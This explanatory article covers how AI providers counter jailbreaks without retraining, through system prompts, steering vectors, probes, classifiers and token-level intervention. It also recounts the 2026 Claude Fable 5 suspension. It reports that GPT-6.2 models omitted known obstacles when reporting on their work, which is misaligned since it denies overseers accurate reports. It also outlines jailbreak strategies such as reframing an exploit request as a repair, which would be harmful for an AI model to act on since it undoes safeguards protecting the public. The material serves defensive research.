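# Steering language models without retraining as a rapid response to jailbreaks and policy changes

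## What can be changed in a deployed model without retraining

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and the same weights then serve every user. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that training a model to behave differently takes large datasets, a lot of computing and access to the training pipeline. Without changing the weights, the provider, the company that runs the model, can rewrite the instructions that precede each conversation, supply different documents, adjust how the model chooses words, alter the numbers the model computes as it runs, or have another system block some requests. These methods matter most when a fix is urgent, such as when a new way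 round the safeguards is circulating, the model keeps repeating a false claim, or company policy has just changed.

Suppose a museum offers visitors an assistant and instructs it not to reveal the hiding places in a children's treasure hunt. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model into doing what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a visitor might learn where the bronze owl is by asking for a short story about a guide who finds it. If testers make 200 such attempts and 30 reveal a hiding place, the attack success rate is 15%. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the assistant declines a harmless request. It might refuse to tell a visitor where the lift is because the question resembles one about the hunt. An assistant that refused every question beginning with "where" would have an attack success rate close to zero, but it would be useless to visitors.

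### One request, step by step

Before the question about the lift reaches the model, the provider's software puts the system prompt in front of it. The system prompt contains instructions from the provider or the museum, including the rule about hiding places. Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages, perhaps a floor plan, to the same input. The model receives all this as one long text.

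A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds of numbers per token in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

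Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so that the activation for "lift" can come to reflect the floor plan. The feed-forward part transforms each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list they received and do not replace it. For layer 13, leaving out some rescaling, this gives

h₁₃ = h₁₂ + a₁₃ + m₁₃

where h₁₂ is the activation that leaves layer 12, a₁₃ is the contribution of attention and m₁₃ that of the feed-forward part. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer removes it, and the same holds for anything the provider adds from outside.

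After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation, the only one that depends on the whole input, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, which the software uses to pick a token. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

### Where a provider can intervene

Instructions are the easiest thing to change, and they are the baseline for other methods. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often outperforms methods that change the model's internals. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) draws the same conclusion from AxBench, a large benchmark of ways to control model behaviour. But models follow instructions less reliably as conversations grow longer, and because the model itself is unchanged, new instructions don't help once an attack gets round the system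 prompt.

Retrieved text is another part of the input that the provider controls. If the museum moves its lift, the provider only needs to supply a corrected floor plan. The provider can also make retrieval depend on the request. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) proposes using a warning signal from the activations to trigger a document search before the model produces its first word.

Software can adjust a model's token probabilities just before it picks a token. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes defences that inspect these probabilities for signs of an unsafe answer and raise the scores of tokens that begin a refusal.

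Finally, a separate system can screen the request or the answer and block it or send it elsewhere, for example to a more cautious model. These filters range from simple text matching to safety classifiers that are language models themselves. Simple filters are fast but brittle. More elaborate ones cost more and slow the answer down; a monitor as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of each request, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A filter doesn't change the model's own behaviour, so a request that gets past it receives the same answer the model would have given without the filter.

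All of these changes depend on the provider running the model. Barez and colleagues observe that once a developer has published the weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the filter. The same person can also leave out the system prompt or a correction to the activations.

### The steering equation

Altering the activations is the least familiar of these interventions, but the arithmetic is short:

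h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation of one token at one chosen layer. The steering vector v is a fixed list of numbers of the same length as h, usually the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples. The steering strength α is a number that scales v, and h' is the activation that the model carries forward in place of h. For example, with three numbers instead of 4,096, if h is (2, −1, 0.5), v is (0.5, 1, 0) and α is 2, then h' is (3, 1, 0.5). A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction, and an α of zero leaves the model unchanged.

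*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) indexes the same equation by layer and token position, and the provider has to choose both. Some researchers add the vector only to tokens after the user's prompt. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, add it to the prompt as well.

In their experiments, they computed a refusal vector for each of three open models with two to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. When they subtracted the vector, the models failed to refuse between 80% and 85% of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused at least 97% of 100 harmless requests. A user of a hosted service cannot subtract the vector, since that requires access to the model's internals. A provider would add it, but doing so for every user would make the model refuse almost all harmless requests. There is therefore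 a case for a gate, a test that decides whether steering applies to a given request or token.

Cheng and colleagues also traced how adding the vector affects the model. When they held the attention scores, which set how much each token draws on the others, at their unsteered values, steering lost only about 9% of its effect on average. When they instead froze the content that attention carries between tokens, it lost 64%. The vector seems to work much more by changing that content than by changing how much each token draws on the others.

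*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies that found steering highly sensitive to the choice of α, and warns that one fixed value often works poorly across varied requests. A vector v derived from one set of examples also often has a weaker effect on related but different tasks. Barez and colleagues conclude that steering works better as a complement to other modifications than as a safety tool on its own.

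### Where the method came from

Researchers developed this form of steering in 2023, on models that are now several generations old. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method computes a vector from the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", without the optimisation that earlier work had used to find each vector. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* and distinguished between reading a concept in a model's activations and controlling it. They typically derived a direction from between 5 and 128 examples. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive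 Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) objected that a single pair of prompts gave unreliable results. They averaged over hundreds of pairs and tested seven behaviours, including refusal, on Meta's Llama 2. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of the refusing answer to multiple-choice questions was 0.78 without intervention, 0.86 with the vector and 0.95 with a system prompt that asked for refusal. Combining the vector and the prompt gave 0.92, slightly less than the prompt alone, although the combination did best for most of the other behaviours.

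### Where "training-free" ends

A training-free change computes no gradients and updates no weights (a model's adjustable numbers). A gradient measures how the error on a set of examples would change if each weight moved slightly. Training repeatedly computes gradients and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The definition needs both conditions because several methods leave the main model's weights unchanged but still train something alongside it.

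| Change | Main model's weights | Gradients | Training-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or retrieved document | Unchanged | None | Yes |
| Fixed rule for adjusting token probabilities | Unchanged | None | Yes |
| Steering vector from averaged activations | Unchanged | None | Yes |
| Steering vector found by optimisation | Unchanged | For the vector | No |
| Learned prefix (trained numbers in place of written instructions) | Unchanged | For the prefix | No |
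| Retrained safety classifier | Unchanged | For the classifier | No |
| Probe on the model's activations | Unchanged | For the probe | Borderline |
| Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | Changed, or extended with small adapters | For the weights or adapters | No |

Some steering methods require training. Zou and colleagues offer vectors that need no gradients, but also a variant that trains small adapter matrices to reproduce the vectors' effect. Jin and colleagues keep the model frozen but train a second network to move its activations along a curved path. They report that this is the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. A provider that uses only training-free methods therefore gives up some of the best results.

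A steering vector is faster to produce than a fine-tuned model. Panickssery and colleagues computed one for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Both are fast enough for an emergency response, though fine-tuning also needs more memory, and both would take longer on a far larger model. The vector's more useful advantage is that it stays separate from the model, so the provider can weaken it, restrict it to some requests or switch it off without producing and checking a new set of weights.

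A probe must be trained, but it can be added to a deployed model without changing the model itself. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations and scores them for a property such as harmful intent. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled requests through Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded the activations at a middle layer and trained the probe on them by gradient descent, leaving Gemini unchanged. A score above a chosen threshold can trigger a safeguard in place of the normal answer. The probe adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. The best probes performed nearly as well as full language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has put such probes into Gemini products. The researchers say their techniques do not much reduce the success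 of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A probe is not training-free by the strict definition, but it leaves the deployed model unchanged and can gate a steering vector that is training-free. It is sensible to describe this combination as partly trained and to count the time spent labelling examples and training the probe as part of the response time. A probe can also flag legitimate users' requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with separately trained classifiers, all set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe came close to the classifiers in resisting jailbreaks, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

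A working probe also does not guarantee a working steering vector. *Detection Without Correction* reports that attempts to correct false statements by steering failed in all seven models tested, even though probes could detect a signal of the problem. A provider that needs a quick fix therefore has reason to use blocking or retrieval where detection works but steering has not yet passed its own test.

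### From first report to withdrawal

A response to a jailbreak has eight steps: detect, choose, build, test, serve, release, watch and withdraw. In the museum, detection begins when a staff member reports that the story trick reveals hiding places. The provider reproduces the trick, measures how often it succeeds and chooses a remedy. A new line in the system prompt may be enough. If not, the provider builds something stronger, such as a steering vector with a gate that responds to questions about the hunt. It then tests whether the attack success rate falls and whether visitors can still ask for the lift. If either test fails, the provider rebuilds the remedy or chooses another.

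A vector that passes has to run in the serving engine, the software that handles many users' requests at once, without slowing the service for everyone. The provider then makes a staged release, turning the change on for a small share of traffic and widening it if the measurements stay acceptable. Monitoring continues afterwards, because attackers will try new stories and the museum will change its exhibits. The provider may withdraw the vector months later, when a retrained model makes it unnecessary, or roll back to the previous configuration within the hour if visitors report that the assistant refuses ordinary questions, such as where the lift is.

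## Assessing a report and choosing the kind of change

Assessing a reported jailbreak starts with checking whether it works. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic reviewed the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already available in public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and said it found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce something dangerous, so on this account there was nothing to fix.

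If the attack works, the provider has to judge how urgent the problem is, then pick a change that stops the attack soon enough without blocking too many legitimate users.

### Scoring severity

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, saying that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations Anthropic's most capable models for defensive security work. The scale has five levels, 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

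Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and other public models.
- Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
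- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and so does one so obvious that it might as well be public. One that took months of specialist work scores zero.

The provider adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the report is CJS-0 and the provider doesn't score the other three. The provider can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. Anthropic lists some possible reasons for raising it. A single output might be serious enough on its own, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak might combine with other unfixed problems. Or there might be no near-term mitigation, because the attack exploits a basic capability that will take a long time to patch. This last reason depends partly on how fast the provider can respond, so having a quick, tested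 change available can keep a report at a lower level.

Suppose a tester reports that presenting a request as a homework exercise gets a coding assistant to list security flaws in web software. The provider reproduces the trick and finds that free scanners already detect most of the same flaws, so the capability gain is low. Breadth is moderate because the trick works on several kinds of flaw. Ease of weaponisation is high because it works at the first attempt, and discoverability is high because anyone might think of it. The report would probably still rank above informational. If the scanners detected all the flaws, it would drop to CJS-0.

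Anthropic makes a similar point with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in very common software that was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A provider therefore has to run both the jailbroken model and the tools available on the day of the report, and compare the results.

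When the scores are added, a weak trick that anyone can repeat may total as much as an expert-level one that few people could find, though the two call for different responses. The provider can fix part of this by raising a level, but that relies on its judgement of its own product. The scale also leaves out how much a fix would affect legitimate users, so a provider can use it to decide how urgently to act but not which change to make.

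The scale also covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic says that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is out of scope and that the company doesn't try to prevent it. The museum's hiding places are in a system prompt, so the story trick would have no rating on the scale, and the museum would have to decide for itself how much a spoiled treasure hunt matters.

### Blocking a class of attacks after one example

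A report usually describes one successful attack, but the provider wants to stop the many similar ones that will follow. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed focusing mainly on this problem, because attackers had publicly broken even advanced defences within hours of release. Providers would watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples. The researchers built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to test the idea.

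The benchmark uses six attack strategies. The attacker has a second model rewrite the request until it works, hides the request inside another task, redefines the model's rules, supplies many examples of bad behaviour, escalates gradually over a conversation, or encodes the request. Each strategy also has an altered version, withheld from the defence, to imitate attackers who modify a trick once the provider has blocked it. The researchers ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all now several generations old. They placed Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter safety classifier, in front of each model.

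All the defences start from generated variants of known attacks. The researchers gave another model, Llama 3.1 70B, one successful attack and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write a new attack of the same kind with a different harmful aim. They repeated this 1,000 times per strategy. Some variants were useless, but starting from one example of each strategy, the researchers got 5,000 to 6,000 training examples in total.

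Peng and colleagues then compared five ways of using them. Three are training-free:

- A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and the system blocks any request that fits one.
- The system finds the five stored attacks most similar to a new request and shows them to the safety classifier as examples.
- A language model writes a short reminder that the system attaches to every user's prompt.

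The fourth defence trains a very small classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. Like a probe, it needs almost no training. The fifth fine-tunes the safety classifier itself.

Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. After one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the altered versions. The text patterns reduced attack success more than fifteenfold on the original strategies but did much worse on the altered ones, as did the small classifier. This is expected of a filter that matches surface features. Showing stored examples to the safety classifier held up better against alterations, and the attached reminder sometimes did better on altered attacks than on the originals.

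The variants account for much of this. Fine-tuning on the observed examples alone left an average attack success rate of 12% across original and altered attacks. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Variants also roughly halved the attack success rates for the text patterns and the small classifier. They hardly improved the attached reminder, but without variants the reminder had a lower attack success rate than both the text patterns and the fine-tuned classifier. A prompt change is therefore a sensible first step for a provider with one example and no time to generate more, and a retrained classifier can replace it once the variants are ready. Generating more variants helped more than using a larger model to write them.

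All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests in a test on real ChatGPT conversations. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned classifier, partly because the researchers reset its threshold after training to keep the refusal rate where it had been. They also point out that the classifier had probably never seen this collection of conversations until they trained it on some of them, which would make the result look better than it should. A provider whose users ask about chemistry or computer security might see a larger increase.

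The benchmark counts examples rather than hours, so it does not directly show how quickly a provider could respond. Training takes one pass over at most about 12,000 prompts, half of them harmless, which would take around two hours at the pace Panickssery and colleagues recorded for a model of similar size. Finding the attack could take much longer. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and they warn that rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges better than cases where one answer can do great damage. They also leave open how well the defences hold against attackers who know how they work.

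The benchmark did not include steering, so it can't show whether a vector built from the same examples would match a retrained classifier. Later work, such as Google DeepMind's probes, reduced the compute needed to run classifiers. In June 2026, Anthropic had to retrain a classifier in response to a single report about a model already on sale.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, while Fable 5 went on general release behind safety classifiers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this range of requests the safety margin and made it much larger for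 Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive did not specify the national security concern, and that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

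The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, reviewed their work, and Willison (2026) quotes her description. The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added new code with planted ones and asked Fable 5 for a security review, which it refused. When they presented the job as an ordinary repair, the model did it. They then used a manual process with several steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability.

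Anthropic considered this minor. It found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could also produce the one exploit demonstration. These results would put the capability gain at or near zero on the draft severity scale. But Anthropic was a party to the dispute and wrote the scale afterward, so the scale's agreement with Anthropic's assessment is weak evidence.

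Anthropic's own rules also give some reason to doubt its claim that the technique reached only routine defensive work. In its published list of what the Fable 5 classifiers cover, Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find as low-risk, and exploit development as high-risk, a category it expects to block. Most of the Amazon findings seem to be low-risk and the exploit demonstration high-risk. So the safeguards did let through something they were meant to stop, even though an attacker could have got the same thing elsewhere. Much of the disagreement about severity is about which of these facts should count for more.

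The government appears to have applied a far stricter standard, at least for a time. Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, summarises Wired's reporting that officials told Anthropic to make the model impossible to jailbreak before they would approve its release. Security specialists think this can't be done with current technology. Anthropic had said much the same on 12 June, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

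Most outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic on the suspension, even though the safeguards had not held. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, reports that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Moussouris and others signed an open letter asking the Secretary of Commerce to lift the controls, and CyberScoop counted dozens of cybersecurity experts among the signatories. CyberScoop also quoted Senator Mark Warner, who asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision, given the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The security firm 0DIN attributed the suspension to a different jailbreak that had spread online, and said it already had 11 that worked on Fable 5. The Amazon report is the likelier cause, because both Anthropic and Kahn name it.

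Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to target the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8, so a legitimate user still gets an answer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

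A block rate of 99% is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic says the few cases that get through may yield some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic's figure also covers only the technique in the report. Peng and colleagues found that defenses worked clearly less well on altered attacks, and Anthropic gave no comparable number.

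It also did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, though it acknowledged that the classifier flags benign coding and debugging requests more often and promised to refine it. In July, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", arguing that software flaws remain in place when a model's restrictions make them harder to find. The classifier addressed the government's complaint but somewhat worsened the problem that she and other defenders had raised.

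It is unclear how much of the delay was engineering, because Anthropic has not said how long it took to train the classifier. If that work began after the directive arrived, it took at most eighteen days, the time between the directive and its removal. Fable 5 was unavailable for one day more. During that time Anthropic also reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware also reports that this review came before the controls were lifted.

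The sequence of approvals suggests that negotiation mattered a good deal, and that a faster classifier would have shortened only part of the standoff. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it cleared Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. It evidently considered who would have access as well as what the classifier could block. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, made when the controls were lifted, which said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

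### Matching the change to the problem

Switching a model off is quick and needs no examples, but it also cuts off every legitimate user. Moving a classifier's threshold is almost as quick and less drastic. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.8, and a new jailbreak scores 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 blocks the jailbreak within minutes, but also blocks every legitimate request that scores between 0.65 and 0.8. In Anthropic's terms, this enlarges the safety margin. Retraining the classifier can raise the jailbreak's score instead. Peng and colleagues cut attack success this way while holding the refusal rate nearly steady. A provider can lower the threshold as a stopgap and raise it again when the retrained classifier is ready.

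If a model lacks a fact, a few sentences in the system prompt may be enough, without a classifier. In August, Willison (2026) quoted a Claude system prompt that gave the dates of the Fable 5 suspension and return, which happened after the model's training data ended. A classifier could have blocked questions about the suspension but not answered them.

Steering is worth considering when the provider wants the model itself to behave differently on requests that a filter would miss or block too bluntly. A museum that rents a model can't steer it, but the museum's developer can still rewrite the system prompt or put its own filter in front of the model.

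The times below are rough estimates for a team that already has the tools and has reproduced the attack. They exclude testing, release and outside approval, which took up an unknown share of the eighteen days in the Fable 5 case.

| Change | Time to build | Data needed | Reach | How to reverse it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Minutes to hours | One example of the attack, or none for a new fact or rule | Every conversation that uses the prompt, as long as the model follows it | Restore the old text | The provider, or a developer who builds on the model |
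| Stored examples | Minutes to hours | At least one example, preferably with generated variants | Requests that resemble a stored example | Delete the examples | The provider, or a developer with their own filter or document search |
| Steering | Minutes for a vector on a small model, longer with a gate | From a handful to several hundred contrasting examples | Every request, or only those the gate selects | Set the steering strength to zero | Whoever runs the model and can alter its activations |
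| Classifier threshold | Minutes | Harmful and harmless requests with known scores | Every request near the old threshold, including legitimate ones | Restore the old threshold | Whoever runs the classifier |
| Retrained classifier | Hours to days | One or more examples, thousands of generated variants and as many harmless requests | The reported attack and many altered versions | Reinstall the previous classifier | Whoever can train and run the classifier |
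| Fine-tuning the main model | Hours for a small model, days or weeks for a large one | Hundreds to thousands of examples | The model's behaviour in general, with possible side effects elsewhere | Reload the old weights or remove the adapter | The provider, or a customer to whom it offers fine-tuning |

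## Changing instructions, stored examples and token choice

The quickest changes alter the text the model reads or the tokens it picks. None of them edits activations, so a provider doesn't need software that supports activation steering. Some read activations to detect when a change is needed, and some need a component that has to be trained first.

### Added instructions

The provider can put an instruction in the system prompt, where it covers the whole conversation, or add it to the end of each user message, just before the model's answer. Either way, the provider only edits text, and the new behaviour starts with the next request. For the museum, one extra line could forbid revealing hiding places through stories, poems or games.

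OpenAI made a change of this kind in Codex, its coding agent, in November 2026. Its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but according to Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), they were more likely to omit known obstacles, such as a missing file, when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. The company could therefore ease the fault without retraining the models, but developers who run them in other software have to write their own instructions.

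*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an instruction against deliberate attacks, which the Codex instructions did not face. The instruction, Goal Prioritization, tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, and the researchers used it as a comparison for their own defence. They ran 12 types of attack, based on 100 harmful requests, against four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The instruction reduced the average attack success rate across the models from about 65% to about 25%. The rate with the instruction was 7% on Llama 2 but 44% on Mistral 7B, and on all four models the instruction made almost no difference to requests written in a cipher.

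It also made Vicuna 7B, the only model checked for this, refuse many more legitimate requests. Its refusals of ordinary requests rose from none to 13%, and its refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, rose by 20 percentage points from an already high 37%. On a service where few people attempt jailbreaks, far more users would run into those refusals than would try the attack.

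Very general instructions can fail in the other direction, by changing too little. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried "Generate safe responses" as a baseline for reducing toxic text and got only marginal gains. A similar line about fairness did little to reduce gender bias. The Codex instructions dealt with a specific fault and worked better, but they were also given to a far stronger model, so it is hard to tell how much the wording mattered.

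The main evidence that prompting beats steering in general comes from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. Each test pairs an ordinary request with a concept that the answer must include. A language model grades the answer on whether it contains the concept, follows the request and reads fluently, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. On two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, prompting did best overall, followed by fine-tuning. Steering vectors computed from averaged activations, which need no training, scored far lower. A learned method from Jin and colleagues has since outscored prompting on AxBench, but prompting is still the strongest option for a provider that can't train anything. AxBench provides little evidence about jailbreaks, though, because its requests don't try to make the model abandon its instructions.

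### Stores of known attacks

Instead of describing an attack in an instruction, a provider can store examples of known attacks. An embedding model turns each example into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request arrives, the system converts it in the same way and finds the closest stored examples. It can block the request if the match is close enough, or show the examples to a safety classifier or the model itself to illustrate what to refuse. To cover a new attack, the provider only has to add an example.

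A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two lists a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the museum's story trick has the list (3, 4), with two numbers in place of the hundreds or thousands in a real system. A request for a poem in which the guide finds the owl comes out as (4, 3), so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The question about the lift comes out as (4, −3) and scores 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the system blocks the poem and answers the question. But it might also block a child who asks for a bedtime story about an owl in a museum. Storing harmless requests next to the attacks would help, because the system could then check which kind a new request is closer to.

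In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, stored examples worked better than text patterns against altered attacks. But a store can't stop the first use of a technique that resembles nothing in it, and a well-disguised attack may not resemble the right entries. Liu and colleagues compared the activations that different prompts produce and found jailbreak prompts in a region between plainly harmful and harmless instructions, mixed in with the harmless ones. Searching by meaning could easily miss such an attack.

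The opposite error, blocking a harmless request, is also likely because many jailbreaks wrap a short request in a long template. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, put harmless requests into attackers' formats, and their defence wrongly stopped 46% of them. That defence monitors the answer instead of searching a store of examples, but a store that matches whole texts would probably be at least as prone to this error, since the template can make up most of the text.

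### Intervening while the model writes

Some attacks are easier to recognise from the answer than from the request. Liu and colleagues tracked activations token by token during successful jailbreaks. At the end of the prompt, the activations often resembled those of a harmless conversation, but they moved towards the harmful region as the model wrote. This shift happened almost immediately in Vicuna, but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2.

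The simplest way to intervene is to raise the scores of tokens that begin a refusal, and some of the defences that Wong and colleagues describe do this. Adding a number b to a token's score multiplies its odds against all other tokens by eᵇ, which is about 20 when b is 3. If a model would begin its answer to a jailbreak with "Sorry" 2% of the time, this raises the figure to about 29%, so the jailbreak still usually works. If a visitor looking for the lift would get an apology instead of directions 0.1% of the time, that figure rises to about 2%. More recent methods therefore check the answer for a warning sign before intervening.

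Park and colleagues take their warning sign from the token scores themselves. They use one list of words and phrases typical of compliance, such as "certainly", and another typical of refusal, such as "sorry". At each token t they average the ten highest scores from each list and subtract:

Sₜ = (average for compliance) − (average for refusal)

When Sₜ is negative, the model leans towards refusing, whatever word it writes. In failed attacks this typically happens early, while in successful ones it happens late or not at all. The paper's rule stops an answer and replaces it with a standard refusal if the first negative value comes after the fifth token. Taken literally, this would also stop a harmless answer that never leans towards refusal, so the rule presumably exempts such answers somehow.

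The rule needs no training. Across four open models and three types of attack, with 60 harmful requests for each combination, it reduced attack success from 39.6% to 13.1% and halted none of the plain harmless questions. Most of the reduction came from attacks that nest the request inside fictional scenes, where average success fell from 58% to 3%. Against attacks that append an optimised string of characters, success fell from 77% to 8% on Qwen but only from 57% to 53% on Mistral. The rule had no effect in any model on attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

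The method stopped 46% of harmless requests written in an attacker's format, which would include some role-play and fiction. A gate that also requires a sign of harm before the first token reduced this to 12.6%. The timing signal is only modestly good at predicting which attacks will succeed. It scored 0.784, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.748 for a simple check for refusal keywords. The word lists are in English, so a provider would need new ones for other languages.

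*Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) presents SafeNudge, a method that tries to redirect an unsafe answer instead of halting and discarding it. As the model writes, a small classifier uses its last-layer activation to estimate whether the answer is becoming unsafe. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system in effect adds an instruction mid-answer by inserting a hidden sentence, phrased as if the model had noticed its own mistake and was about to correct it. The system then repeats the last few visible tokens, so that the user sees a smooth continuation, and lets the model carry on. It does this at most once per answer.

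That classifier is effectively a probe, and it has to be trained. Fonseca and colleagues used 3,900 pairs of prompts and answers, including harmless counterparts of harmful requests, such as planning a donation to a charity instead of a theft from one. They then tested SafeNudge on Llama 3.1 8B with 260 new harmful prompts, forcing each answer to begin with a phrase of agreement to imitate a successful jailbreak. SafeNudge reduced unsafe answers from 55.4% to 25.0%, but each token took about a third longer to produce, and performance on ordinary instructions dropped by about 5%. A modified version of FUDGE, an earlier method that reweights the candidate tokens at every step, left 45.4% of answers unsafe and took about three times as long as the undefended model.

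On a version of the same model with its safety training removed, SafeNudge reduced unsafe answers only from 82.7% to 72.3%. The hidden sentence seems to depend on the model already being inclined to refuse, so it will probably help little when a model fails because it never learned to treat a request as harmful.

TrajGuard, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, also reads activations but trains nothing. To set it up, they ran 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the model and recorded activations at the eight layers where the two groups differed most clearly. For each group they computed the average and the spread. During an answer, TrajGuard measures how far the current activation lies from each average, relative to that group's spread. With a single number z, average μ and spread σ, the distance would be

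d = (z − μ)² / σ²

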